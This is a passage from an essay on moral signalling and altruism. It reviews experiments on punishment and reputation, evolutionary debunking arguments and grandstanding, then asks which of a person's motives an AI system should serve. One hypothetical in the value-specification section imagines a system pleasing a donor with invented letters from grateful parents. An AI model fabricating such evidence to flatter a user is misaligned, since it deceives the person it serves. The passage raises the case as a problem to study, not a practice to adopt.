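Michael McCullough's research group thinks even figures like these may exaggerate how willing people are to punish on behalf of strangers. Estimates depend heavily on how experimenters offer the choice. Kurzban and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which 74% of participants gave up some of their own money to take money from someone who had divided a sum unfairly, but the same choice also rewarded someone who had been fair. When other researchers separated punishment from reward, only 15% of participants punished unfair people, which was not significantly more than the percentage who punished fair people.

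In *Do humans really punish altruistically?*, Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough (2013) designed an experiment to remove several such problems. Victims of unfair treatment punished, but witnesses did not. The witnesses felt more envy of the unfair person's gains than moral anger. A further experiment suggested that earlier studies had found more punishment partly because many asked participants what they would do if someone behaved unfairly, and people overestimate how angry they will be. Batistoni and colleagues also collected decisions in advance, so some of their participants might not have punished a real culprit in front of them.

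In 2018, Eric Pedersen, William McAuliffe and McCullough reported five experiments in which a stranger insulted someone. Participants punished the stranger for insulting them and, to a lesser degree, for insulting a friend. When the victim was another stranger, participants generally felt some anger but did not punish the insult.

These findings weaken the common argument that people must have an unselfish love of justice because they punish on behalf of strangers in the laboratory. They also leave less punishment for the signalling theory to explain. They don't rule out punishment by bystanders, which researchers have observed in the street and in small-scale societies.

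### Why reputation might matter when nobody is watching

Some people still help and punish in private. The driver who pushes £100 through a letterbox looks like a counterexample to the claim that people behave well for the sake of their reputation, but defenders of the claim have an answer.

Jordan and Rand (2019) argue in *Signaling when no one is watching* that people often act as if their reputation were at stake without checking whether it is. Checking takes effort, since even an empty street may have a witness behind a curtain. It also looks bad, for the same reason that Hoffman and colleagues say people distrust those who calculate. A driver who has usually faced consequences for bad behaviour may therefore pay up without considering whether tonight is an exception.

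Jordan and Rand's main example is a workplace charity collection for homeless people. Suppose you miss it because of a meeting, and on the way home you see someone insult a homeless man. If colleagues were watching, confronting the person who insulted him would be an especially good way to show that you care, because you had no chance to donate. They predict that even with no colleagues there, you will feel angrier and be more likely to speak up than if you had been present for the collection.

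In seven anonymous online experiments with 8,440 people, participants reported more outrage at someone else's selfishness when they had had no chance to share money themselves. In four more, with 6,076 people, they were also more willing to pay to punish it. The costly-signal model predicts this pattern in public. In private, punishment signals nothing whether or not people can also help, so the pattern suggests a habit that people carry over from public life.

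A simpler explanation is that people who have just refused to share may feel like hypocrites if they condemn selfishness, or may sympathise with the selfish person. If so, the chance to share should reduce outrage and punishment only among people who would refuse to share. Jordan and Rand report some evidence that it also reduces them among people who would share.

They also compared people who tend to deliberate with people who rely more on rules of thumb. The less deliberative participants responded more to the chance to share when deciding whether to pay to punish someone anonymously. This difference did not appear when their reputation was at stake, or when they only reported their outrage, which cost them nothing. One would expect this pattern if deliberation helps people notice that an expensive signal has no audience.

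There is weaker evidence that concern for reputation explains why having a chance to share affects outrage. Participants who had no chance to share reported more concern about their reputation, and those who reported more concern also reported more outrage. But being angry about selfishness may itself make people think about how they look. The researchers had also originally included one of the two measures for a different purpose. The experiments concerned outrage and punishment, so they support a similar explanation of anonymous kindness only by analogy.

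### The price of misjudging a stranger

Another explanation applies even to someone who does check. Delton, Krasnow, Cosmides and Tooby (2011) argued that people can never be certain they will not meet a stranger again, and that wrongly assuming they won't is the more harmful mistake, because it may lose them a whole relationship, while wrongly expecting to meet again wastes a favour.

Suppose we and a stranger can each do the other a favour in every encounter. In this invented example, a favour takes 1 point from the giver and gives the receiver 3. The stranger does a favour first and will continue for as long as we return it. If we meet only once, we end up with 2 points if we return the favour and 3 if we don't, so generosity leaves us 1 point worse off. If we would otherwise have met ten times, returning every favour gives us 20 points. If we don't return the first favour, the stranger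 stops and we end up with 3, so selfishness leaves us 17 points worse off.

If *p* is the probability of meeting again, generosity is the better choice when

17*p* > 1 − *p*,

that is, when *p* is above 1/18, or about 6%. Even someone who is 90% sure of never seeing the stranger again should return the favour.

In the past, almost every encounter may have carried a real chance of meeting again. *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* observes that in many communities people rarely deal with anyone whose identity they don't know. Suppose nine in ten encounters lead to more, and we hear an unfamiliar accent in 80% of one-off encounters but only 10% of the others. Out of 100 encounters, we would hear the accent in 8 one-off encounters and 9 that lead to more, so people with the accent would still be slightly more likely than not to return. In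 a city where only one encounter in ten leads to more, we would hear it in 72 one-off encounters and 1 other. The chance of meeting again would be about 1%, too low to make returning a favour worthwhile. City dwellers may be generous to strangers because their minds are suited to villages, where people usually meet again.

The result depends on how partners respond to a bad start. If the stranger would forgive us after one unreturned favour, needless selfishness would lose us only 2, and generosity would be better only when *p* was above a third. Matthew Zefferman (2014) and Jonas Zimmermann and Charles Efferson (2017) have also criticised the original model.

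The calculation concerns function and does not identify a motive. Evolution could have produced people who estimate *p* well and are cautious about acting on it, or people who simply like helping strangers. People of the second kind would be just as useful in a village, though they might give away more in a city.

### Whether anything could count against signalling

Critics can reasonably object that these replies make the theory impossible to refute, because nothing the driver does on any particular night could count against it. Defenders can explain her paying in front of witnesses as signalling, and her paying alone as a habit she formed by signalling.

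Some versions of the theory have made predictions that could fail. Jordan and Rand would have been wrong if people's private outrage had been the same whether or not they had a chance to share. The claim about watching eyes was also testable, and it did badly. The danger is that defenders will explain each failure afterwards. For example, the theories that Bradley and colleagues tested did not predict that passive observers would have the largest effect. One proposed explanation is that participants worried about meeting these observers outside the laboratory. That may be so, but it can't count in the theory's favour until it has been tested in a new experiment.

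Tests are more informative if they compare situations in which the motives would lead people to act differently.

| Change in the situation | Active wish for a good reputation | Habit formed by reputation | Wish to see oneself as good | Concern for the other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months of experience that nobody finds out | Stops helping | Gradually helps less | Keeps helping | Keeps helping |
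| Helping would look bad to others | Does not help | Tends not to help, even in secret | Helps if it seems right | Helps |
| The same gift would do less good than expected | Gives if others are impressed | Gives as usual | Gives if it still feels generous | Gives less, or gives elsewhere |

Suppose a retired engineer discovers a dangerous mistake that nobody else has noticed in a manual he wrote years ago. Correcting it under his own name would embarrass him, and correcting it anonymously would earn him no credit, so a wish for a good reputation gives him no reason to do either. If he sends the correction and then checks that the publisher has used it, he is probably concerned about the people who rely on the manual. He may also want to see himself as responsible, but that gives him less reason to check, because sending the correction would be enough.

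Batson's students who felt empathy were similarly glad when a victim escaped the shocks by chance. There is less evidence about the effects of long experience of anonymity. Most laboratory experiments end within an hour, which is too short for a lifelong habit to fade. A better test would give people the same private choice every week for months and remind them that nobody could find out what they chose. A decline in generosity would support Jordan and Rand, unless people were just getting bored. If generosity did not decline, and people gave more when the recipient's need was greater, that would count against the habit explanation.

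None of these tests would show whether compassion evolved because it attracts partners, since that is a claim about function. The claim would be weakened if observers did not prefer compassionate people, or if compassionate people made no better partners. Batistoni and colleagues' results give some support to the claim about helping. When two candidates had spent different amounts on help, partners chose the one who had spent more in 63 of 65 cases, and people who had spent more on help later returned a larger share of the money. The preference was much weaker for punishment, where partners chose the bigger spender in 36 of 56 cases. People who did not punish were also more trustworthy than people who did not help, so a reluctance to punish is weak evidence of whether someone would make a good partner.

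## Whether a signalling origin discredits moral motives or beliefs

Suppose biologists proved that compassion evolved because it attracted partners. Critics might then say that a plumber who fixes a poor neighbour's boiler for free doesn't really care about the neighbour. They might also say that, even if he does, he has no good reason to believe he ought to help.

Moral motives and moral beliefs can each be sound without the other, though people often confuse the two. A doctor may prescribe the right drug only because it earns her a commission, and a loving grandfather may be wrong about what is good for a baby. The philosopher Barry Lam thinks humans evolved to recognise what is morally good but not to be motivated by it. If so, a person's moral beliefs may be sound even if their motives are not.

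### From function to motive

The argument about motives goes like this:

1. Compassion evolved because it made people look trustworthy to possible partners.
2. If a feeling evolved because it had a certain effect, people who act on the feeling want that effect.
3. So the plumber, who acts on compassion, wants to look trustworthy.
4. Someone who helps because he wants to look trustworthy does not really care about the person he helps.
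5. So the plumber does not really care about his neighbour.

The argument needs the premise that people want whatever effect made a feeling evolve. That premise is false as a general rule, since a hungry person wants food, not calories. A cynic could say that moral feelings are an exception, but would have to explain why. Wanting to look trustworthy also doesn't imply not caring about others, because the plumber may want both a good reputation and a warm house for his neighbour.

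Yudkowsky (2009), in *Cynicism in Ev-Psych (and Econ?)*, argues against inferring people's motives from the evolutionary function of their emotions. He describes evolutionary psychologists as completely cynical about why humans have an emotion, mildly cynical about what triggers it, and not usually cynical about whether people feel it. If a man says he loves his wife's mind, an evolutionary psychologist might check ten years later whether he finds her ideas less interesting now that other people find her less attractive. If he does, her looks probably helped sustain his love, but it would not follow that he had only ever wanted her body and had invented the rest to seem committed.

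Yudkowsky also argues that natural selection is more likely to have produced several simple mechanisms than one complicated mechanism for scheming. If people looked for partners who would stay, the easiest way to be chosen was to be someone who would stay. As he puts it, "One simple way to signal quality X is by having quality X." Evolution could also have added a mechanism that weakens the commitment once it is no longer advantageous, but he thinks anyone who claims it did should show it with an experiment.

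Yudkowsky was arguing against Robin Hanson, who replied in the comments that he had mostly been talking about distal causes, meaning the reasons a tendency evolved. The two had earlier disagreed about why the logician Raymond Smullyan wrote puzzles in informal language. Yudkowsky thought Smullyan wanted readers to understand them. Hanson answered that humans evolved to do what signals high status and, where possible, to believe they have a nobler purpose. He then granted that Smullyan may well have consciously intended to help readers understand.

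That concession removes much, but not all, of the disagreement. According to Hanson's essay *The Cynic's Conundrum*, a cynic can accept that high motives fill people's conscious thoughts and still claim that low motives better explain their overall pattern of behavior. Smullyan's wish to be understood might be sincere and yet have little influence on how he wrote.

#### Where donors make an effort

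This is why Simler and Hanson emphasize donors' failure to compare charities, though laziness or trouble with large numbers could also explain that failure.

Burum, Nowak and Hoffman (2020) designed experiments that help to separate these explanations. According to Crampton's *Effective duty* (2020), participants received money that they could save, give to a relative, or give to a charity or a stranger, and the researchers multiplied the amount. Participants took account of the multiplier when the money was for themselves or their family, but they gave about the same amount to charities and strangers whatever the multiplier. Poor arithmetic can't explain the difference, because the calculation is no harder when a stranger gets the money.

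Donors may have reasons other than reputation for not giving more when the multiplier rises. A donor who wants a stranger to have a £10 meal can give £10, or only £5 if the researchers double it. People who care only a little about strangers also have less reason to think about the multiplier than they do when their own savings are at stake.

Even if reputation is the right explanation, it may explain when people care without showing that they don't care. A father who wakes at the first sound from his own baby may sleep through the crying next door. Natural selection explains why his concern is selective, but he still cares about his baby. To show that a donor wants credit, we need to know what would satisfy the donor once they feel concern. Evidence of selective effort is a reason to suspect some donors of wanting credit, but it does not show that people in general want whatever their feelings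 evolved to get them.

### From origin to justification

The argument about beliefs says nothing about what anybody wants:

1. People make the moral judgements they do because others rewarded them or their ancestors for making them.
2. We can explain those judgements in this way without assuming that any of them are true.
3. If we can explain a judgement without assuming that it is true, the person who makes it has no justification for it.
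4. So nobody has any justification for their moral judgements.

Richard Joyce defended a broader version in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). Sinclair's *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology* quotes Joyce's best-known illustration, in which you discover that someone once slipped you a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. The discovery doesn't show that Napoleon won, but Joyce thinks it puts your belief on the "dubious list" until you find other evidence. He argues that moral judgements are in a similar position. Humans probably evolved to recognise boulders partly because there were boulders to avoid. On Joyce's account, we evolved to make moral judgements because they made people more cooperative, which they would have done whether or not any of them were true.

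In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Sharon Street (2006) directs a similar argument at moral realists, who think some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes. She lists judgements that people in many cultures share, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers and that altruism is a reason to admire someone, and then reverses each one. A creature that thought it had a reason to harm its children, or to punish anyone who helped others, would have left few descendants. Signalling theories explain more specifically that people admire altruists because those who admired and chose them got better partners.

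Street asks realists how evolution's influence on our moral judgements relates to the moral truths they believe in. If there is no relation, evolution is no more likely to have led us to those truths than wind and tide are to carry a boat to Bermuda. Our moral judgements are then probably mostly wrong, and could be right only by coincidence. The realist can instead say that evolution favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths. Street rejects this on scientific grounds. Creatures that felt they had a reason to feed their young left more descendants because they fed them, and adding that they had correctly perceived a moral fact does not improve the explanation.

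*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises empirical and theoretical doubts about the evolutionary hypotheses that Street and Joyce rely on. Street calls her own evolutionary claims speculative, and says that people inherit at most a basic tendency to feel that something is called for, not a full moral judgement. The signalling version of the debunking argument relies less on biology, because praise and blame can shape a child's judgements within a few years, regardless of how her ancestors evolved.

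#### Two replies

A realist can accept that social rewards shaped people's moral judgements but deny that this makes those judgements unreliable. Sinclair gives the example of judging that Jones does wrong by torturing someone. We can explain this judgement without mentioning wrongness, by saying that the observer saw the victim's agony and evolved to condemn such things. But if the agony makes the act wrong, the observer is responding to the right thing, and would not have condemned Jones if there had been no agony. Similarly, a girl may learn to object to cruelty because her friends admire people who do, and still object only when someone is being cruel.

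The reply assumes that agony makes acts wrong, which is the kind of judgement in dispute. Sinclair answers that the debunker must prove that people would make the same judgements whatever the moral truth was, and that we can use a moral assumption to test that proof. He also rejects the premise that a justified belief must be partly caused by the fact it is about. We are justified in believing that the sun will rise tomorrow, though tomorrow's sunrise plays no part in causing that belief. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, goes further and argues that all three main objections to the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts fail.

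These answers show that an evolutionary origin does not by itself make moral judgements unjustified. They are less reassuring to someone who wonders whether humans started from the right moral assumptions. Darwin imagined that if people lived like hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A philosopher in that society could use the realist's reply, arguing that her judgements reliably respond to the presence of brothers and that their presence makes killing them a duty. The realist would still think she was wrong about the duty.

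Street's own answer is to give up realism. On a constructivist view, what a person has reason to do depends on the judgements they would hold in reflective equilibrium, roughly the state in which their principles and their judgements about particular cases fit together after careful thought. There is then no independent truth that our evolved judgements could have failed to match. The plumber can still make mistakes. For example, he may think he has no reason to help an unpleasant neighbour when his own principles imply that he does. But he does not have to show that his concern for others came from a process that reliably leads to moral truth, because that concern is part of what makes it true that he has a reason to help.

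The disadvantage of constructivism is that a consistently cruel person may have no reason to stop being cruel. Many people find that harder to accept than the coincidence Street objects to. Her dilemma also doesn't force anyone to become a constructivist, since a determined realist could instead conclude that our moral judgements are unreliable.

### Judgements that display well

Signalling theories predict that moral judgement will go wrong where what impresses observers differs from what matters, so they can help us decide which moral beliefs to check first. If we learned only that a pill had affected all of someone's beliefs about Napoleon, we would not know which of those beliefs to check first.

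Effective giving is the best-studied example. Burum, Nowak and Hoffman argue that people reward behaviour that is clear-cut and easy to observe. Anyone can see whether a colleague gave something, but it is hard to find out how many people the gift helped. In their later experiments, participants who could reward donors did not reward them more when the gift did more good. They also ignored other things that are normally hard to observe, including how much the donor gave. A sentiment that spread through genes or culture by winning such rewards would make people keen to give but careless about the results.

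An observer who ignores the size of a gift is rewarding neither results nor sacrifice. Better evidence that people reward sacrifice comes from *The Sacrifice Halo* (Nemirow, 2022), a thesis reporting 11 studies. In one, participants judged nominees for a humanitarian prize, and both the hours a nominee had volunteered and the number of families they had fed affected the judgments. In another, participants judged candidates for "Recycler of the Month" or "Employee of the Month". They gave only the recyclers credit for extra time, and gave the employees more credit for results than the recyclers.

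The recyclers who spent more time also seemed warmer, which helped explain why participants admired them more. Participants judged a less efficient employee to be less competent, but not a less efficient volunteer. The honest-signal account predicts these results if observers want to know whether someone would make a good friend. Giving up a Saturday suggests that a person will give up time for others, while feeding forty families in an hour may only show that they are well organised.

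However, observers aren't indifferent to results. When Nemirow showed participants an effective and an ineffective donor side by side, they thought better of the effective one. When they saw each donor alone, they gave credit for generosity but not for effectiveness. The credit for generosity is hard to reconcile with Burum and colleagues' finding about the amount donated. When asked what else a donor might have considered, only about a quarter of people mentioned any alternative, and three times as many mentioned spending the money on himself as mentioned another charity.

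Participants thought less of a donor who had passed over a more effective charity, and even less of him if he had known about it. So people seem to give less effectively partly because better options don't occur to them. A charity that wants more effective gifts might do better to show donors the alternatives than to complain about their motives.

Donors' opinions of their giving are also misleading. *Meta-analyses on Charitable Giving* (Hornsey, Spence and Chapman, 2026) combined 416 results from 124 papers with 74,797 participants.

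| | Correlation with giving | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.25 | 0.21 to 0.29 |
| Effectiveness, when researchers measured it | 0.42 | 0.35 to 0.48 |
| Effectiveness, when researchers varied it | 0.03 | −0.10 to 0.17 |

A correlation of 0.42 would account for about 18% of the variation in giving, and one of 0.03 for about 0.1%. Hornsey and colleagues suggest that people may see themselves as effective altruists but give as empathic altruists would. Perhaps donors decide a charity is effective after deciding to support it. But results differed widely between studies, and the confidence interval is consistent with a modest effect of real information about effectiveness.

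Concern for reputation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Psychological barriers to effective altruism*, a review that takes an evolutionary approach, lists parochialism and conformity as causes alongside status. Parochialism alone could lead a donor to prefer a local hospice to a malaria charity, even if nobody heard about the gift.

*Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (2025) studied effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with their money and time. Participants made 16 decisions about donating money to causes with a higher or lower impact. Those who agreed more strongly that we should help everyone impartially did not give more to the effective causes, but those who felt moral concern for a wider range of beings did. Agreement may have made little difference because nearly all effective altruists already accept the principle.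 Still, the result suggests that the breadth of people's moral concern predicts what they will do better than their agreement with an impressive principle does.

### How far selective debunking can go

The claim that people overrate sacrifice assumes that benefit to the recipient matters more. That assumption is also a moral judgement, and it wins approval in some circles. Among effective altruists, a donor may gain more credit for calculating how much good a donation does than for an act of heroism.

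The problem is greater for anyone who hopes to use evolution to discredit some moral principles and save others. In 2012, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued that equal concern for everyone survives evolutionary debunking, because natural selection would have favoured concern for relatives and partners instead. Signalling weakens this defence, because someone who professes concern for all may seem an unusually kind and trustworthy partner, so social reward could explain that principle too. But people also want friends who will put them first, and the theory doesn't predict which of these preferences had more influence.

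Reflection can't provide a completely neutral standard. Street points out that when we reflect on a moral judgement, we test it against other moral judgements, which evolution has also influenced. If we put all of them aside, we can't say that rewards led us away from the truth, because we have no idea what the truth would be. The debunker may reply that this ignorance is a reason to give up our moral beliefs. But we can't check our senses or our reasoning without relying on them either. *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers* attributes a close objection to Katia Vavova, who argues that evolutionary debunking works only if it leads to scepticism about everything.

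Selective debunking avoids the problem as long as it leaves in place a standard that the person accepts. A donor who says he gives to help sick children can't dismiss evidence that his charity helps very few of them. If he learns that he chose the charity because his colleagues admire people who run marathons for it, he has a good reason to check how many children it helps. Evidence that fasting helps very few people would not give a monk a reason to stop, because he never claimed to fast in order to help others.

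Social reward is also easier to investigate than natural selection in the distant past. We can ask whether the donor would think as highly of the charity if his colleagues were indifferent to it, or test this by moving him to an office where they are. If his opinion changed with the audience while the facts about the children stayed the same, it would deserve less weight. If his opinion didn't change, we would learn less about its origin but have one less reason to doubt it.

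### The ethics of moral display

People can win approval by what they say about right and wrong as well as by what they give. In *Grandstanding* (2020), Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke argue that using moral talk for this purpose is usually wrong. They define a grandstander as someone who wants others to think them morally impressive and speaks to satisfy that desire.

Suppose a sports coach drives off from a service station without one of the children and comes back ten minutes later. In the parents' online group, one parent calls it careless, another says the coach should be suspended, and a third says that anyone who really cared about children would be calling the police. Tosi and Warmke call this escalation "ramping up". If each parent is trying to look more caring than the last, the group may end up with a view that none of them would have reached alone.

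Tosi and Warmke think grandstanding makes groups more extreme and leaves listeners cynical about moral claims. They also object that it uses other people, including the coach, as material for a performance. They draw partly on psychological research in which most people rate themselves as morally better than average, which gives them a flattering image to defend. In 2019 they and the psychologist Joshua Grubbs also published six studies of Americans, the largest of which began with 2,519 people. Participants who reported using moral talk to gain status also reported more political and moral conflict in their lives. But quarrelsomeness may lead people both to seek status and to get into arguments, so the studies do not show that grandstanding caused the conflict, let alone that it made public debate worse.

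Neil Levy defends moral display in *Virtue Signalling Is Virtuous* (2021). He draws on experiments by Jordan and colleagues in which people who punished selfishness proved more trustworthy, and argues that showing commitment to a norm is a legitimate function of moral talk. Moral talk can do this even when the speaker doesn't intend to show off. Levy adds that the number of people who condemn an act, and how confident they are, is evidence about whether it was wrong. For example, the twentieth parent to criticise a coach shows the others that one more person has thought about it and agrees, though she may have no new argument.

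The experiments support Levy's case less than they might, because they tested costly punishment rather than cheap talk. His point about numbers also depends on people making up their own minds. If nineteen parents agree with the first one because they want to look caring, twenty messages are little better evidence than one. A reader who can't tell which parents decided independently should probably treat the twenty messages as stronger evidence than one message but weaker than twenty independent ones.

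Evan Westra, in *Virtue Signaling and Moral Progress* (2021), argues that moral display can improve behaviour even when it is motivated by vanity. He draws on Cristina Bicchieri's theory that people follow a social norm partly because they expect others to follow it and think others expect the same of them. In a workshop where most of the mechanics dislike the racist jokes but each thinks the rest enjoy them, one man might object mainly to impress a new colleague. Whatever his motive, the others learn that somebody minds, and the next objection is easier to make.

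The same process could spread a bad norm, for example if a mechanic won approval by mocking anyone who complained. Good intentions can also put people off. *No good deed goes unpunished* (2021), a review of the social costs of helping, notes that people often hold negative stereotypes of socially conscious people. If the mechanics think only prigs complain about jokes, the objection may confirm the stereotype more than it changes what they expect of each other.

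Tosi and Warmke advise against accusing individuals of grandstanding, since outsiders can rarely tell why someone spoke. They prefer that people ask themselves whether they are speaking to do good or to look good. Even a correct accusation doesn't show that the person's claim is false. A father who writes to the group only to impress the other parents may still be right that the coach should have counted the children before driving off.

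## Which of a person's motives an AI system should serve

We can often judge moral talk without knowing the speaker's motives, but it is harder to act on someone's behalf without knowing theirs. Suppose a wealthy woman asks an AI system to manage her giving, saying she wants to help sick children. Her bank records show that she gives mostly at charity dinners that her clients attend. If the system follows her stated aim, it will send the money quietly to wherever it helps the most children, but if it infers her aim from her past giving, it may favour donations that her clients will see.

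Her request is a small case of value specification, which means telling an AI system what to aim at on people's behalf or enabling it to learn this. People who work on the problem often say that AI systems should serve "human values". On the genuine-concern view, the phrase is fairly clear in her case, because she wants roughly what she says she wants, even if she is bad at getting it. On the hidden-motive view, it could mean either the aims people profess or the aims that guide their behaviour. If she mainly wants to see herself as good, the system might please her most with moving letters from grateful parents, even if those parents were invented.

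People can usually avoid deciding which of their motives to serve because one act serves several. A charity dinner raises some money for children and wins the donor some esteem. But a very capable system could deliver either one without the other, so it would have to determine which she wanted.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, divide the task of aligning AI systems with suitable values into two problems. The technical problem is how to make the systems act on the values we intend, and the normative problem is which values those should be. Dale and Saad think the normative problem has received relatively little attention, and they doubt that human preferences are the right answer to it, since some people are sadists and humanity's moral record is poor.

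### Wei Dai's two-part agent

In *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Wei Dai (2009) described an imaginary agent as a test for methods of turning human preferences into a precise goal. We know exactly how the agent works, so we can ask what result a proposed method would give for it and whether we would accept that result.

The agent has an unconscious part, the "master", which wants health, sex, status and power. Its conscious part, the "slave", does all the acting and talking. The conscious part wants pleasure, freedom from pain, and anything else the unconscious part has made it want. The unconscious part can't act, but it can give the conscious part pleasure and pain and rewrite its goals, normally without the conscious part knowing.

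For example, the unconscious part may make the agent obsessed with number theory because mathematicians can win status by working on it. Years later, the number theorist suddenly decides that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and that he should go into politics and philanthropy. He doesn't know that he changed his mind because philanthropy now offers more status.

Wei Dai pointed out that the agent resembles people in several ways. It honestly says that it loves mathematics for its own sake. It wants pleasure but would refuse a machine that stimulated the pleasure centres of its brain all day, because someone attached to one has little chance of gaining status. It can also seek power for sincerely altruistic reasons and lose interest in altruism once its power is secure. He acknowledged that the model leaves out weakness of will.

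The philanthropist is a harder case than the homeowner whose concern for newts might end as soon as someone guaranteed the value of her house. While his present goals last, he really wants to help people and would do so even if nobody found out. But the unconscious part of his mind produced that desire to gain status, and may later remove it.

#### Three ways to serve him

Wei Dai saw three possible answers to the question of whose preferences an AI system should extract. To compare them, suppose the philanthropist has £1 million and the system has found three ways to spend it. The figures are invented.

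| | Children helped | Gain in status, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous gift to the best charity | 200 | 0 |
| Hospital wing with his name on it | 120 | 70 |
| Sponsoring an opera season | 0 | 100 |

If the system treats the agent as one individual, it will sponsor the opera, because on this view the unconscious part's aims are the agent's real ones and philanthropy is only a means to them. Wei Dai's reason for taking this view seriously was that every mind contains routines that pursue smaller tasks. If we examined one of them alone, its task would look like an ultimate goal, but we wouldn't count it among the person's true preferences. His objection was that the conscious part has experiences and the unconscious part, by assumption, does not, and perhaps only conscious beings matter morally. The conscious part also makes the day-to-day decisions and could rebel, for instance by building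 an altruistic AI system and switching it on before the unconscious part could remove its altruism.

If the system serves only the conscious part of a person, it will make the anonymous gift. Wei Dai objected that the conscious part's goals are neither stable nor consistent. A system that had read those goals a few years earlier would have spent the money on number theory, and it seems wrong for the result to depend on when the system reads them.

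One reader asked why this should matter. Chance also has a lot to do with whom we fall in love with, and most of us don't love the person any less when we think about it. Another imagined applying the rule to a boy who values sweets and video games and thinks girls are disgusting. A system that protected his present goals would keep him that way forever. Someone else replied that this would be good for the boy, and that he himself, when young, would have seen growing up as a disaster close to death. Most adults would want the boy's goals to change, but they are judging by the goals they have now.

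If the system compromises between the two aims, it will probably build the hospital wing. Suppose it scores each aim as a share of the best available result and gives helping children a weight of *w* and status a weight of 1 − *w*. The wing then scores 0.6*w* + 0.7(1 − *w*), compared with *w* for the anonymous gift and 1 − *w* for the opera. The wing scores highest when *w* is between about 33% and 64%, but no fact about the agent determines what *w* should be.

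Wei Dai attributed the compromise view to Robin Hanson but said he didn't understand the reasons for it. Hanson explained in the comments that the conscious part could hold goals closer to the unconscious part's aims, so those goals would need adjusting less often. He saw a drawback in closing the gap between the two sets of aims, because the gap often helps a person win allies and closing it would make the person more honest about unattractive aims. Wei Dai then asked what the conscious part would owe the unconscious part if it could take over completely by creating a powerful AI. Hanson found such a takeover hard to imagine without redesigning the whole mind, since neither part can function without the other.

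Hanson's answer is sensible advice when a person's conscious and unconscious parts have to coexist. It is less useful to the designer of an AI system, who may be able to help one part prevail over the other. The designer then needs a moral reason, as well as a practical one, to serve the unconscious part at all.

#### Whether there is a master to serve

Some readers denied that we owe the unconscious part anything. One proposed that the real master is natural selection, an idea another reader credited to Yudkowsky. Natural selection made people want status because status helped their ancestors reproduce, but few of us think it has any moral authority. On this reading, the philanthropist is "a slave with no master", and his craving for status is left over from evolution rather than the wish of a second person inside him.

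This argument applies to anyone who confuses function with motive, but not to Wei Dai, who replied that he meant unconscious parts of the mind, which are active now. Whether people have such parts is an empirical question, and we can apply Batson's test for goals to it. If the philanthropist unconsciously wants status, we should expect them to look for another way to get it when one closes, and to lose interest in a cause that no longer brings it.

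Another commenter gave two reasons to doubt that the mind contains anything so strategic. The first was that status-seeking doesn't explain why so many talented people take up mathematics, because too few mathematicians gain much status. A general tendency to become absorbed in whatever one's society encourages would explain it better. The second was that torture wouldn't hurt if an unconscious strategist controlled pain, because the strategist could switch pain off whenever that was useful.

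A different objection was that neither part is a real agent. One reader compared the conscious part to a graphics chip, which draws pictures while the rest of the computer does most of the computing. In this reader's view, conscious thought is largely an observer and a spokesman, and it takes credit for choices that other processes make. Treating each part as a little person with its own wishes then raises the original puzzle again for each part. Another reader replied that Wei Dai had posed a moral question about a simplified agent and had not claimed to describe a human.

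The objection is a good reason not to talk about the rights of the unconscious. But the philanthropist still has conflicting tendencies, and the system has to decide which of them to serve with the £1 million.

#### When the parts come into conflict

In *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents*, Scott Alexander (2010) changed the model to allow for weakness of will. In his version, the unconscious part controls what the person does, while the conscious part controls only what the person says. If a man praised the rainforest but never did anything for it, other people would soon notice, and so would his own conscious part, which could then no longer sound sincere. So the unconscious part permits some good deeds, to convince both other people and the man himself.

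Scott Alexander writes that he once crossed the road to avoid a beggar, which was odd whether or not he wanted to give. In the model, crossing the road let him keep both his money and his belief that he was compassionate. After thinking about it, he saw how silly it was and expected not to do it again. The choosers who declined to click a free button in the moral wiggle room experiments did something similar.

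If the model is right, an AI system can change the balance between a person's conscious and unconscious parts just by telling the truth. Scott Alexander suggests that the unconscious part benefits when the conscious part reasons badly, because a man who never works out that his concern for the rainforest implies he should cycle to work can go on driving without embarrassment. Even an assistant that only answers questions therefore can't be entirely neutral, since mentioning cycling would force him either to cycle or to think less of himself, and tactfully leaving it out would help him keep driving as before.

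Several readers were unconvinced. One compared the model to the extra circles that astronomers once added to save a bad theory of the planets, and thought evolution could more easily have made people better liars. Others said that avoiding a beggar is a rational way to avoid an awkward conversation, like ignoring a salesman's call. Scott Alexander admitted that he couldn't predict when people would openly criticise their own unconscious reactions, such as a terror of flying that persists even though they know it is safe. The model shows how conflicting aims could produce familiar behaviour, but it is not good evidence that they do.

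### What people would want on reflection

Perhaps a system should ask what the philanthropist would want if he understood all this. Idealised preferences are what a person would want with more knowledge, reflection and consistency. Yudkowsky's version, coherent extrapolated volition (2004), applies the idea to everyone. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a forum post that proposes an alternative, quotes a summary in which an AI predicts what we would choose if we knew more, thought faster, had spent longer growing up together and "were more the people we wished we were". The AI would repeat the prediction for all of humanity, find the desires on which people converged, and take its goals from those.

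This could help with the philanthropist. Suppose the system shows him that he lost interest in number theory just when he stopped winning prizes. He may feel foolish and go back to mathematics, or he may be glad to have found out but say that sick children still need help. If he would keep the desire to help them after learning how he got it, its origin seems a poor reason to ignore it.

But the procedure predicts the people we wished we were, and people wish they were kinder much more often than they wish they were vainer. It will therefore tend to favour the aims we profess, as Wei Dai's second option does, though it depends less on the date. It may even turn belief in belief into actual belief. The solicitor who says that distant strangers matter as much as neighbours presumably wishes he were someone who did care about them equally. A system that served that person might surprise the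 solicitor by sending much of his salary to flood victims.

It may also be impossible to separate what some people want from what they wrongly believe. A reader of Wei Dai's post gave the example of a man whose whole identity depends on a delusion. Removing the delusion might leave little of his values and no single correct way to rebuild them. The same discussion included a more hopeful comparison with medicine, where doctors heal people using a collection of techniques without a unified theory of healing.

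No one knows whether the predictions would converge, or whether they would converge on only one answer. According to *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Yudkowsky considered his proposal obsolete almost as soon as he had published it.

#### Reflection and status

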